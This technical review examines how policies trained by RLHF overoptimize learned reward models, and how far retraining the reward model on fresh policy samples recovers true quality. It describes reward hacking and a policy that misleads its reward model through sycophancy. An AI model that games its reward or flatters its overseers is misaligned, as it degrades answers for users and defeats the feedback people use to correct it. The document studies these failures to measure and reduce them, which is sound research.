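# How much retraining the reward model on fresh policy samples narrows the gap between learned reward and true quality

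## Learned rewards, true quality and the retraining loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their picks. The reward model's score for each answer then serves as the reward for training the language model, so a person doesn't have to read every answer.

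The reward model only approximates true quality, and a language model trained against it for long enough tends to produce answers where the approximation fails. The score keeps rising while people would say the answers are getting worse, a problem called overoptimization. A common remedy is to collect fresh comparisons on the language model's latest answers, retrain the reward model on them and train the language model again, often several times. How much quality this recovers is hard to determine, partly because studies define improvement differently.

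### From preference pairs to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the recipe that most later work follows. The OpenAI team first fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate example answers to about 13,000 prompts. This produced the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) policy, where "policy" means the model being trained to earn reward. Labellers then ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, they trained the policy to score highly on the reward model. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

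*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example of a preference pair from a public dataset. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma"; the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that office-holders change. The person comparing them chose the second. The reward model is trained on that choice alone, with no information about how much better the second answer was or why.

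To turn such choices into scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write r(A) for the score the reward model gives answer A. Then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If the scores are equal, each response has an even chance of winning. With a one-point lead, A wins about 73% of the time, and with a three-point lead, about 95%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula to the theory of consumer choice, in which a person perceives the worth of each option with some random error and picks whichever seems better. The formula follows when the error has one particular distribution. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

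Adding ten to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the pairs determine only the differences between scores, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself.

In the last step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) nudges the policy towards the answers that scored well, in many small updates. Left alone, the policy may wander a long way from the sensible model it started as, so developers usually subtract a penalty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, write the reward for a single answer y as

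r(y) − β log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

where π(y) is the probability that the current policy writes y, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting policy would have, and β sets how much the penalty counts. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL distance:

KL = Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

The KL divergence between the two policies is zero when they agree and grows as they become more different. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Most studies of overoptimization plot it on the horizontal axis to show how far training has moved the policy.

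### The gold model experiments

Measuring overoptimization requires knowing the true quality of the answers at every stage of training, and asking people each time is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead froze the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the OpenAI work above and treated its scores as the true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers held out a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. The proxies represent ordinary reward models, and the gold model replaces the human labellers.

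The researchers then optimized against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Because scores have no natural zero, they shifted every model's scores so that the starting policy averaged 0. They also scaled the gold scores to have a spread of 1 and rescaled the proxy scores to match.

The gold score rose, peaked and fell. The proxy score went on rising throughout. With d for the square root of the KL distance, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

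- Best-of-n: gold = d (α − β d)
- PPO: gold = d (α − β log d)

This β is unrelated to the penalty weight above. Roughly, α is how fast quality improves at the start, and β is how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α / 2β, so a smaller β makes the peak later and higher.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, and β changed smoothly enough with size to be predictable. More data also gave higher gold scores and a gentler fall, but the effect didn't follow as simple a law. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. The number of distinct comparisons mattered, and repeated passes over the same ones barely helped. A proxy that guesses has a loss of about 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 brought it to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 brought it to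 0.655. Each round of retraining normally brings more labels as well as fresher ones, so when a retrained reward model beats an old one, some of the gain may come from the larger number of labels.

In these runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and the KL penalty just made the policy stop sooner. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. The penalty alone could remove overoptimization of a single reward model, but only at a weight that substantially reduced performance.

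The experiments above date from the GPT-3 era and look small now. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score achievable with a proxy grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow: going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises that term only from about 2.5 to about 3.6. All the comparisons came from one fixed starting policy, so the result describes the effect of adding labels without updating the policy that generates the samples. The paper leaves adaptive collection to future work.

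The rise and fall also occurs with larger policies. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model for clinical counselling against a reward model built on psychologists' preferences, and measured quality with an outside benchmark. The benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and had dropped to 3.37 by the last step, while the reward kept rising. In a parallel run on creative writing, almost every story at the end contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

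### Why a policy outruns its reward model

Some of the shortfall is ordinary noise. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus an independent random error. Picking the answers with the highest proxy scores then partly selects for positive errors, so the gold score rises by less than the proxy score. If quality and error have equal variance, it rises half as much. Gao and colleagues prove this for normally distributed scores. They also infer that something else must be going on, because well-behaved noise of this kind slows the gold score's rise but never reverses it.

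They attribute the reversal to a change in the answers. A reward model learns from answers the starting policy wrote. If longer answers happened to be better among those, it will learn that longer is better, but it cannot learn where that stops being true. Training then pushes the policy towards answers longer than any in the data. Gao and colleagues report seeing this in other experiments.

The penalized objective shows how fast it can go. Zeng and colleagues give the policy that maximizes it exactly:

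π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp( r(y) / β )

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor exponential in its score. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the usual name for this, exponential tilting. As a made-up example, suppose 1% of the starting policy's answers are of some odd type, the reward model scores that type 5 points above everything else, and β is 1. The factor is exp(5), about 148, so after normalization the odd type rises from 1% to 60% of answers, though the KL distance is only about 2.1 nats. A reward model trained on 100 pairs would have seen perhaps two answers of that type, yet its score for that type now determines most of what the policy writes. If the 5-point advantage is a mistake, it affects the most common type of answer.

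Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, also describe the problem as the policy producing answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. *CoRe* (2026), a paper on video generators, argues that the core problem is the lack of supervision on new kinds of output that optimization itself creates, rather than the reward model's inaccuracy as such. If that's right, the most useful outputs to label next are the policy's most recent ones.

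### The loop

Ouyang and colleagues already noted that collecting comparisons and training the policy can alternate indefinitely, with each new batch coming from the best policy so far, though in practice most of their comparisons came from the SFT policies. Wolf and colleagues wrote the procedure out as an algorithm before running it for four rounds with a simulated labeller. Stripped of options, one round goes like this:

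1. Draw two answers to each prompt from the current policy. In the first round that is the SFT policy.
2. Have a labeller, human or simulated, mark the better answer in each pair.
3. Put the new pairs together with the old ones, or drop the old ones.
4. Train a new reward model on the resulting set.
5. Train a policy against the new reward model, starting either from the SFT policy or from the latest one.
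6. Go back to step 1 with the policy that comes out.

If retraining stops after the first pass while policy training continues, the reward model stays fixed. Gao and colleagues sketched in theory how their PPO formula might extend to several rounds, but left the assumptions for others to check.

### Gold score, accuracy and gap

Studies of the retraining loop report up to three numbers, and confusing them gives the wrong idea of how well the loop works.

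The gold score is the one that matters to the model's users. It can come from a large frozen reward model, a checkable result such as a correct answer in mathematics, or a human verdict. Recovery is how much higher the gold score is than in a run with a static reward model, either at the end of training or at the same KL distance. Comparing at the same KL distance requires both runs to use the same training method. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL distance than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, so 10 nats represents less optimization with PPO than with best-of-n.

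Reward model accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons that the reward model gets right. It is easy to measure and needs no gold score, but it is a poor guide to how well a policy trained against the reward model will turn out. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) collects earlier evidence that more accurate reward models do not necessarily yield better language models. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models against 13 reward models each, with a separate reward model as the gold standard. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold score stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even for refined versions of accuracy that they designed to predict the gain better. Part of the reason is that accuracy counts every mistake equally, while a mistake has little effect on training if the policy almost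 never writes the answer or the reward model already scores it low.

When Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model, its accuracy didn't show whether the retraining had worked. They listed the bad habits their policy had picked up, built about 15,000 new pairs in which an answer with none of the habits beat an answer with at least one, and added them to the original 30,000 or so. Accuracy went from 78.48% to 78.61%. The benchmark score of the policy trained against the new reward model rose and fell just as before, mostly through different habits. This is a weak test of the full loop, since the old reward model helped choose the winning answers and no psychologist judged the new pairs.

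The proxy–gold gap is the proxy score minus the gold score on the current policy's own answers. It is only meaningful once both scores are on the same scale, because the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example in which the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. The gap can then be arbitrarily large, yet the proxy ranks every answer correctly, and using it to choose the best of n answers does no harm. An average can also hide disagreement among the highest-scoring answers, which affects training most, so Wolf and colleagues compare whole distributions of scores as well as means.

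*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) warns that a reward accurate on a fixed benchmark can still fail once the policy drifts, so it checks its reward against an answer key on all 25,600 answers the policy wrote in a run. The reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true score for all 100 steps, so a developer could have trusted that run's training curve to track true quality.

A narrower gap does not have to mean better answers, though. Take an invented case with scores on Gao and colleagues' scale, where the starting policy sits at 0, and every run stopped at the same KL distance:

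| Run | Proxy score | Gold score | Gap | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static reward model | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | – |
| Retrained, only the proxy score drops | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Retrained, only the gold score rises | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Retrained, both rise | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

In the second row, retraining has halved the gap, but people reading the answers would notice no improvement. Perhaps the old reward model scored long answers too highly and the new one doesn't, but the policy has replaced its long mediocre answers with short mediocre ones. The third row has the same gap as the second, but its answers are better. The fourth row has the best answers, though retraining hasn't changed the gap.

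Gao and colleagues found roughly the reverse of the second row in their own experiments. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score that a policy reached at a given KL distance, which widened the gap, but it did not measurably change the gold score.

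## What theory predicts from retraining in rounds

Gao and colleagues found that when a policy is trained by reinforcement learning against one fixed reward model, its gold score follows d (α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL distance. They then briefly worked out what should happen if developers stop partway, retrain the reward model and continue training.

Suppose the policy travels a total distance d in k rounds of equal length, with a new reward model for each. The law starts afresh every time, with d/k in place of d, so one round adds

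(d/k) (α − β log(d/k))

to the gold score. Summing k of these gives

R = d (α − β log d + β log k)

so k rounds beat a single round by βd log k. Here is the formula with α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 10, values invented for illustration (a d of 10 means 100 nats):

| Rounds | Distance per round | Final gold score | Gain over one round fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.79 | – |
| 2 | 5 | 3.56 | 2.77 |
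| 3 | 3.3 | 5.18 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 6.33 | 1.15 |

The gains shrink only because each row divides the same distance into smaller steps. If each new round instead moved the policy another 2.5 out, every round would add the same 1.58 indefinitely, which is not credible.

Comparing retraining with the one-round figure also overstates its benefit. With these values, a static run peaks at about 1.79, when d is 4.5, and loses more than half of that by d = 10. Four rounds gain about 5.5 points over the end of the static run, but 4.5 over its peak.

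### What the formula assumes

Retraining in k rounds leaves the α term unchanged, since each round contributes αd/k. Gao and colleagues link α to regressional error, the ordinary noise in a reward model's scores. A new reward model trained on the same number of comparisons is about as noisy as the old one, so in each round the same share of the optimization goes toward answers that the reward model overrates by chance. They attribute the β term mostly to failures on answers unlike those in the training data. Retraining adds the policy's current answers to that data, so it can correct some of these failures.

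The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer comparisons overoptimized sooner, so keeping the coefficients constant requires a full new set of labels each round. Four rounds then use four times as many labels as one, and the formula gives no prediction for a fixed number of labels divided among rounds.

Splitting the label budget across rounds would presumably raise β. In the example, if α stays the same, two rounds at least match one as long as halving the labels raises β to no more than 0.57. Four rounds at least match one if quartering the labels raises β to no more than about 1.0. The size of the rise can't be estimated from the paper, because its fitted coefficients vary irregularly with the amount of data, except when the budget is very small. Splitting 8,000 labels four ways would leave each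 reward model with about 2,000, too few to do much better than chance.

Gao and colleagues also assume that distance adds up across rounds. In their PPO runs without a penalty, the KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly linearly. The same holds across rounds if each one moves the policy further in the same direction. But a reward model that corrects its predecessor should change the policy's direction, and two rounds that each cover a distance of 5 at right angles would leave the policy about 7.1 from the start, not 10.

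Adding distances also assumes that each round starts from the previous round's policy. Wolf and colleagues got poor results that way and did best when they restarted from the SFT policy every round, a procedure the formula doesn't describe.

The fitted curve has infinite slope at d = 0, which can't be right. Gao and colleagues therefore expect the law to fail below some minimum distance, which puts a limit on k. They did not estimate that limit.

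### Whether the loop settles down

A separate line of theory, from the study of performative prediction, concerns whether repeated retraining eventually produces a reward model that needs no further retraining. Performative prediction is the study of models whose predictions change the data they later learn from. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give a medical example in which doctors treat patients whose predicted risk passes a threshold, and the treatment changes the outcomes used to train the next model.

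Wolf and colleagues apply this to RLHF in an appendix. Write φ for a reward model's parameters and D(φ) for the answers that a policy writes after training against it. A reward model φ* is performatively stable if

φ* = argmin over φ of the expected loss ℓ(x, y; φ), with the answers drawn from D(φ*)

Retraining a stable reward model on answers from its own policy gives the same model back, so further rounds would waste labels. Stability is about the model's predictions on those answers and doesn't guarantee that the answers are good.

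Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- **Strong convexity.** The loss curves upwards in the model's parameters, by at least some amount γ, which gives it a single lowest point.
- **Smoothness.** Moving a data point slightly changes the gradient of the loss by at most s times as much.
- **Low sensitivity.** Changing the parameters slightly shifts the data distribution by at most ε times as much.

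Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ρ = εs/γ, so the loop converges whenever ρ is below 1. Four rounds leave at most a sixteenth of the original distance at ρ = 0.5 and at most about two thirds at ρ = 0.9. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, the guarantee disappears if any of the conditions fails. Farina and Perdomo add that retraining can then diverge.

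Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO breaks the sensitivity condition because a small change in the reward model can produce a very different policy. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) puts the best KL penalty weight for Ouyang and colleagues' models near 0.01. With a weight of 0.01 and two answers that start out equally likely, the exponential tilting formula gives an optimal policy that writes answer A 99.3% of the time if the reward model scores it 0.05 points above answer B. If retraining reverses that gap, the optimal policy writes B 99.3% of the time, so a shift of 0.1 points replaces nearly all the data for the next round.

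A heavier KL penalty would reduce ε but keep the policy close to its start. Wolf and colleagues used a light penalty, with a weight of 0.0001. When the condition fails, the theorem no longer rules out divergence, but the loop won't necessarily diverge. In their runs, the gains levelled off after about three rounds.

Little of the theory that drops these conditions is usable for RLHF. When ρ is well above 1, finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard, which means it is at least as hard as computing Nash equilibria, a problem with no known efficient solution. If a small change in the model can shift the data abruptly, there may be no stable model. Farina and Perdomo get around this by using a mixture of models and drawing one at random each time. A stable mixture always exists, and for convex losses their algorithm finds one however strongly the models affect the data. But the number of deployments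 it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The smallest proxy in Gao and colleagues' experiments had 3 million parameters, so the guarantee would require millions of rounds.

### When the policy shapes its next reward model

Retraining in rounds can also settle on a bad outcome. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that ordinary retraining tends to do so because the policy training ignores its own effect on the next reward model.

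They describe the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The policy moves first by producing answers, and the reward model responds by fitting the labels on them. Differentiating the policy's objective through that response adds a term to the reward:

effective reward(y) = r(y) + ⟨g, I(y)⟩

Here I(y) is the direction in which the reward model's parameters would move if answer y counted slightly more in its training, and g is the direction that would raise the average score of the policy's answers. Their product is positive when training on y would raise future scores. PPO treats the reward model as fixed and maximizes r(y) alone.

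Without the extra term, training pushes the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates. Labels on those answers correct the reward model's scores for them, but by then the policy has moved to other answers that the reward model misjudges. Gauthier and colleagues call this alignment collapse.

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), puts the missing term back as a correction to the reward. The exact term requires inverting an enormous matrix, so they approximate it. With U(y) for an answer's true quality and a squared-error loss, the approximation is

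−(r(y) − U(y)) ‖∇r(y)‖²

The correction lowers the reward for overrated answers and raises it for underrated ones, and it is larger when a training step on the answer would change its score more. Developers don't know the true quality U, so a second version instead uses the change in the answer's score between the last two reward models. If the latest update lowered the score, the answer was probably overrated.

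The approximation changes the argument by changing which answers earn a bonus. In the exact formula, an answer earns one whenever its label would make the next reward model score the policy's output higher, whether or not the output deserves it. Fully optimizing that term could produce a policy that misleads its reward model, and Gauthier and colleagues describe sycophancy as the optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model into overestimates. The approximation keeps only an answer's effect on its own score, which an honest label moves towards the answer's true quality. The experiments therefore support the approximate correction but provide much less evidence about the exact one.

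The derivation also assumes strong convexity, which did not hold at any of the 81 points checked in a small neural network. The exact and approximate corrections still pointed in nearly the same direction there.

Their main simulation replaces language with points in a ten-dimensional space, where true quality peaks at one target point. The reward model is a network with two layers of 32 units. At each of 4,000 iterations, it is trained on the 50 most recent samples, five of them new. With ordinary retraining, the policy first moved towards the target and then drifted away, while with FPO, which used the true quality in its correction, it reached the target.

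In two follow-up experiments with ordinary retraining, the collapse was easier to avoid. Widening the reward model's layers to 256 units largely eliminated it. Training the small network on every sample collected so far brought the policy close to the target, but enlarging the store of recent samples to 500 did not reliably help. In this simulation, the collapse mostly occurs in reward models that are too small for the task and forget old data.

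The language model experiment used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model as the policy, with a frozen copy supplying the labels. In each of 500 iterations the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt, and the team fine-tuned it on the answer with the highest score, with or without the FPO correction. Another model then compared the finished policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite false answers:

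| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true labels vs. ordinary retraining | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| FPO without true labels vs. ordinary retraining | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with true labels vs. FPO without | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The 63.2% is hard to interpret. That version used the true labels to choose among the eight answers, which no developer could realistically do for every candidate, so some of its advantage came from better information. The labels measured the probability that the frozen Llama model assigned to an answer, and the policy started as the same model. Favouring answers with high labels may simply have kept the policy close to its starting point. The realistic version, which chose without true labels, won 30% of all the questions, lost 25% and tied on the rest. All three policies trained against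 a reward model that kept learning, so the experiment can't show how much retraining helps compared with a static reward model.

### Fresher labels or more of them

Aouad and colleagues, who found that the best gold score grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, derive that growth from a simple model. Every possible answer has an independent quality, drawn from a normal distribution with spread σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers and gives no information about the rest. The best of n normal draws lies about σ√(2 log n) above the average, so the labels cap the gain. The KL distance K caps it too, at σ√(2K). Together,

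gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. Past the point where K reaches the logarithm, extra KL distance buys nothing and risks overoptimization. If p is 1, that point is about 13 nats for 300,000 comparisons, a figure that doesn't transfer directly to PPO runs.

In their experiments with the smallest proxy, the square-root-of-log curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 80.3% for a plain square root. The first two results are too close to show which curve is right for that proxy, but the square root of the log fit better for the larger proxies.

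Quadrupling the labels from 20,000 to 80,000 raises √(log M) by only 7%. If this law holds, collecting four rounds' worth of labels at once from the starting policy would help very little. Nearly all of the large gain in Gao and colleagues' formula would then have to come from labeling fresh policy samples.

In Aouad and colleagues' model, however, choosing comparisons in rounds could improve the gain only modestly. They assume that nobody uses earlier results to pick comparisons, as retraining in rounds does. But the number of labels limits the gain even without that assumption, since M comparisons involve at most 2M answers however they are chosen. For large M, this limit is only about 1.4 times the gain from their one-shot scheme, so choosing comparisons in rounds could increase the gain by at most that factor.

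This is because the theoretical model treats the quality of each answer as independent, so finding one good answer gives no information about others. In a real language model, training towards good answers tends to produce new answers that are also good, and labels on those answers may be far more useful than the theoretical model predicts. How much retraining recovers probably depends heavily on how closely similar answers match in quality, which neither theory measures.

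### Regret when every comparison triggers a refit

Learning theorists usually judge online RLHF by its regret, which is how far the policies in use fall short of the best possible policy, summed over time. In this literature a round is a single comparison followed by a refit, so T rounds means T labels. The results are stated in terms of label counts and don't predict what a third or fourth batch of 10,000 labels would add.

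*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) analyzes a greedy method in which each new policy maximizes the latest reward estimate minus a KL penalty, with no bonus for exploring uncertain answers. Its regret, the total shortfall over T rounds, grows only as log T. Roughly, the shortfall at round t shrinks like 1/t, and rounds 11 to 100 together add about as much regret as rounds 2 to 10.

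In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) applies the less demanding test of whether the answer the reward model ranks highest is really the best one. Total regret on that test stays below a fixed limit however long the process runs. In a simulation with six possible answers, the shortfall was close to zero well before round 100.

The guarantee holds only if the reward model can represent the true reward exactly, the best answer beats every other by a minimum margin, each refit uses all the data so far, and the KL penalty is always measured from the original policy. The limit on total regret then contains a factor of about exp(8B/β), where B is the largest possible score and β here is the weight of the KL penalty. With B = 1, the factor is about 3,000 when β is 1. When β is 0.01, it is e⁸⁰⁰, which makes the guarantee useless in practice.

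Kang also analyses a fixed set of comparisons, all from the starting policy. The expected shortfall then shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons, and the bound doesn't contain the enormous factor. On these bounds, a static reward model does at least as well as one that keeps learning from fresh samples, because the analysis assumes the reward model can represent the true reward exactly. Enough labels of any kind then make it right about every answer the starting policy could write, which rules out overoptimization on unusual answers, the main problem that retraining is meant to solve.

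Deliberate exploration can also fail badly. Li and Yan examine a method that favours answers whose quality is uncertain relative to a benchmark answer. In their example, one answer is better than two others, and the benchmark is the better answer most or all of the time. The method favours the two poor answers because their quality relative to the good one is uncertain. It then draws both answers in each comparison from the current policy, so it mostly compares the poor answers with each other, which doesn't show how they compare with the good one. With a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays far from the best one for a number of rounds exponential in the ratio of the reward range to the KL weight.

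The standard retraining loop also starts by drawing both answers from the current policy. Li and Yan instead draw one answer from the current policy and one from the previous policy, so each label helps to place the new answers relative to the old ones. The regret of their method grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), where β is again the KL weight. For the small weights that developers use, this is close to √T. Their proof covers only a simple setting with a fixed list of answers and no prompts.

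## Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf and colleagues ran the most direct test of these predictions in language models, tracking the proxy and gold scores through each of four rounds.

### Small models and a large judge

The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a dataset and toolkit for simulating RLHF without paying human labellers. One of its 52,000 instructions is to sort a chair, a knife and a fork into furniture and kitchen items. Wolf and colleagues split the instructions into four separate sets: 10,000 for fine-tuning the SFT policy, a pool of 20,000 for comparisons, 20,000 for PPO and 2,000 for testing.

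| Part of the experiment | Setting |
|---|---|
| Policy | 410 million parameters |
| Proxy reward models | 70 million or 160 million parameters |
| Gold model, which also labels | 7 billion parameters |
| New labels per round | 1,000 pairs |
| Policy training per round | 6,000 PPO steps, KL penalty weight 0.0001 |
| Rounds | 4 |
| Repeats | 8 random seeds (4 for one variant) |
| Testing | 2,000 unseen prompts, every 300 steps |

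The gold model, the starting checkpoint for the smaller proxy and most of the training settings come from Coste and colleagues' study of a single round. Wolf and colleagues justify using such a small policy by citing Gao and colleagues, who found that policy size made little difference to overoptimization but called that evidence "very preliminary".

Each round follows the usual loop, with the gold model as the labeller. The new proxy always starts from the same checkpoint and trains for five passes over the comparisons.

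In the main configuration, the proxy trains on all pairs collected so far, so its training set grows from 1,000 pairs in the first round to 4,000 in the fourth. The policy returns to the SFT starting point each round. Wolf and colleagues also tried other ways of carrying data, reward models and policies from round to round, and none did better.

A thousand pairs is very few, about half of what Gao and colleagues' proxies needed to do much better than chance. The set-ups differ, so that threshold may not apply here, but the first proxy was probably weak, which makes the first round easy to improve on. No run trained a static reward model on 4,000 labels, so the results don't separate the effect of fresher answers from the effect of more labels.

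Running all four rounds once took about 35 hours on a single Nvidia A100 processor, and scoring the results with the gold model took another 18. Eight repeats of one configuration therefore took more than 400 hours of computing, which partly explains the size of the models.

To combine the repeats, Wolf and colleagues grouped all the checkpoints into bands by KL distance and averaged the gold scores within each band. Runs that stayed close to the SFT policy have no checkpoints in the upper bands, so the right-hand ends of the curves may average fewer runs than the rest.

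### From the first round to the fourth

The first round, ordinary RLHF with a static reward model, failed in the usual way. Past a KL distance of about 200 nats, the gold score collapsed and turned negative. A negative score doesn't necessarily mean the answers were worse than the SFT policy's, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, but Wolf and colleagues describe the fall as severe.

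Two hundred nats is a large shift for answers of at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), averaging roughly 0.8 nats or more per token. By comparison, picking the best of 256 sampled answers shifts the distribution by at most about 4.5 nats in total, according to a bound that Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) use in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*.

Retraining brought the proxy and gold curves closer together in each round. It also raised the gold score that the policy reached at each KL distance, which the KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' runs did not do. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at the distances where the first policy had collapsed. The larger proxy gave consistently higher gold scores than the smaller one.

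Wolf and colleagues published these results as curves, with no table of gold scores. The curves and text show the order of the rounds and roughly where the collapse happens, but not how many points each round added.

The gains shrank over the rounds. Wolf and colleagues write in their NeurIPS abstract that performance gains "plateau", and in the paper they date this to the end of the third round. With only four rounds, that judgement rests on a single step, from the third to the fourth. A longer experiment might have shown a real plateau, slow further gains, or a decline.

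Wolf and colleagues link the slowdown to the narrowing gap, since a proxy closer to the gold model needs less correction. The experiment's design would produce a slowdown anyway. The second round doubled the proxy's training data, but the third increased it by only half and the fourth by a third. Each policy also restarted from the SFT policy and trained for 6,000 steps, so later policies had no more time than the first to benefit from a better proxy.

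Some overoptimization was left after the fourth round in every variant they tried.

How much a developer would gain from retraining depends on what it is compared with. The biggest improvement over the first round was at high KL, where the collapse occurred, and a developer could have avoided that region without extra labels by stopping the first policy earlier. A heavier KL penalty would probably have helped too. Wang and colleagues trained policies of 1 and 1.7 billion parameters against fixed proxies, with a penalty weight of 0.005 and the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold score. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in gold score. Yet the gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, and ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. In an exploratory run with the weight lowered to 0.001, it fell 0.067 standard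 deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 at weights of 0.01 and 0.05.

Penalty weights from different papers aren't strictly comparable, because the rewards are on different scales. But Wolf and colleagues' weight was 50 times smaller, so some of the gain from retraining in their experiment may have come from repairing damage that a normal penalty would have prevented. A fairer test would compare the best gold score in the first round with the best in the fourth. The frontier moved up with each round, so the peaks presumably rose too, but by less than the difference at 200 nats suggests.

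### Comparing whole distributions of scores

To compare whole distributions of scores as well as averages, Wolf and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic for testing whether two samples come from the same distribution.

They begin by standardizing each reward model's scores, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This makes two reward models identical if they differ only by a constant and a positive multiple. Suppose R₂ = aR₁ + b with a above zero, and R₁ has mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then R₂ has mean aμ + b and standard deviation aσ, and

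(R₂ − aμ − b) / (aσ) = (R₁ − μ) / σ

Such differences don't affect how policies rank by reward, but they change the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty weight. At a weight of 0.0001, though, the penalty has little effect anyway.

Next, both reward models score the same answers from the current policy. Write p for the standardized proxy scores and g for the standardized gold scores. The squared discrepancy is

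MMD² = average k(pᵢ, pⱼ) + average k(gᵢ, gⱼ) − 2 × average k(pᵢ, gⱼ)

where the first two averages leave out the pairs in which i and j are the same answer. The function k measures how alike two scores are:

k(a, b) = exp( −(a − b)² / 2ℓ² )

It equals 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by ℓ. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, scores are as similar across the sets as within them, so the result is about zero.

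In an invented example, the gold model gives half the answers +1 and the other half −1, while the proxy gives four answers in five +0.5 and the rest −2. Both sets of scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so comparing the means would suggest perfect agreement. With ℓ = 1, the three averages are 0.568, 0.694 and 0.545, and the squared discrepancy is 0.17. The proxy rates most answers as fairly good, but the gold model rates half of all answers as bad.

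Something like this seems to happen late in each round. In Wolf and colleagues' main configuration, the discrepancy fell at first and then rose again at high KL in all four rounds, with the fastest rise in the first. They place the turning point where the policy's answers most closely resemble those in the proxy's training data. Until then, the policy is moving towards answers that the gold model has labelled, and the proxy's scores are distributed much like the gold scores. Further training moves the policy away from those answers.

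Beyond that point PPO keeps selecting whatever the proxy scores highly, so the proxy scores probably bunch together near the top, while the gold scores still distinguish good answers from those that only resemble them. Overrated and underrated answers can partly cancel in the average, so the means can stay close even as the distributions diverge. This would explain the faster rise in the first round, because all the labelled answers came from the SFT policy and PPO starts moving away from them immediately.

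The measure can also fail to detect errors because its formula pools the scores and ignores which answer received which score. If the gold model scored half the answers +1 and half −1, and the proxy reversed every score, the two distributions would match and the discrepancy would be about zero, even though the proxy ranked every bad answer above every good one.

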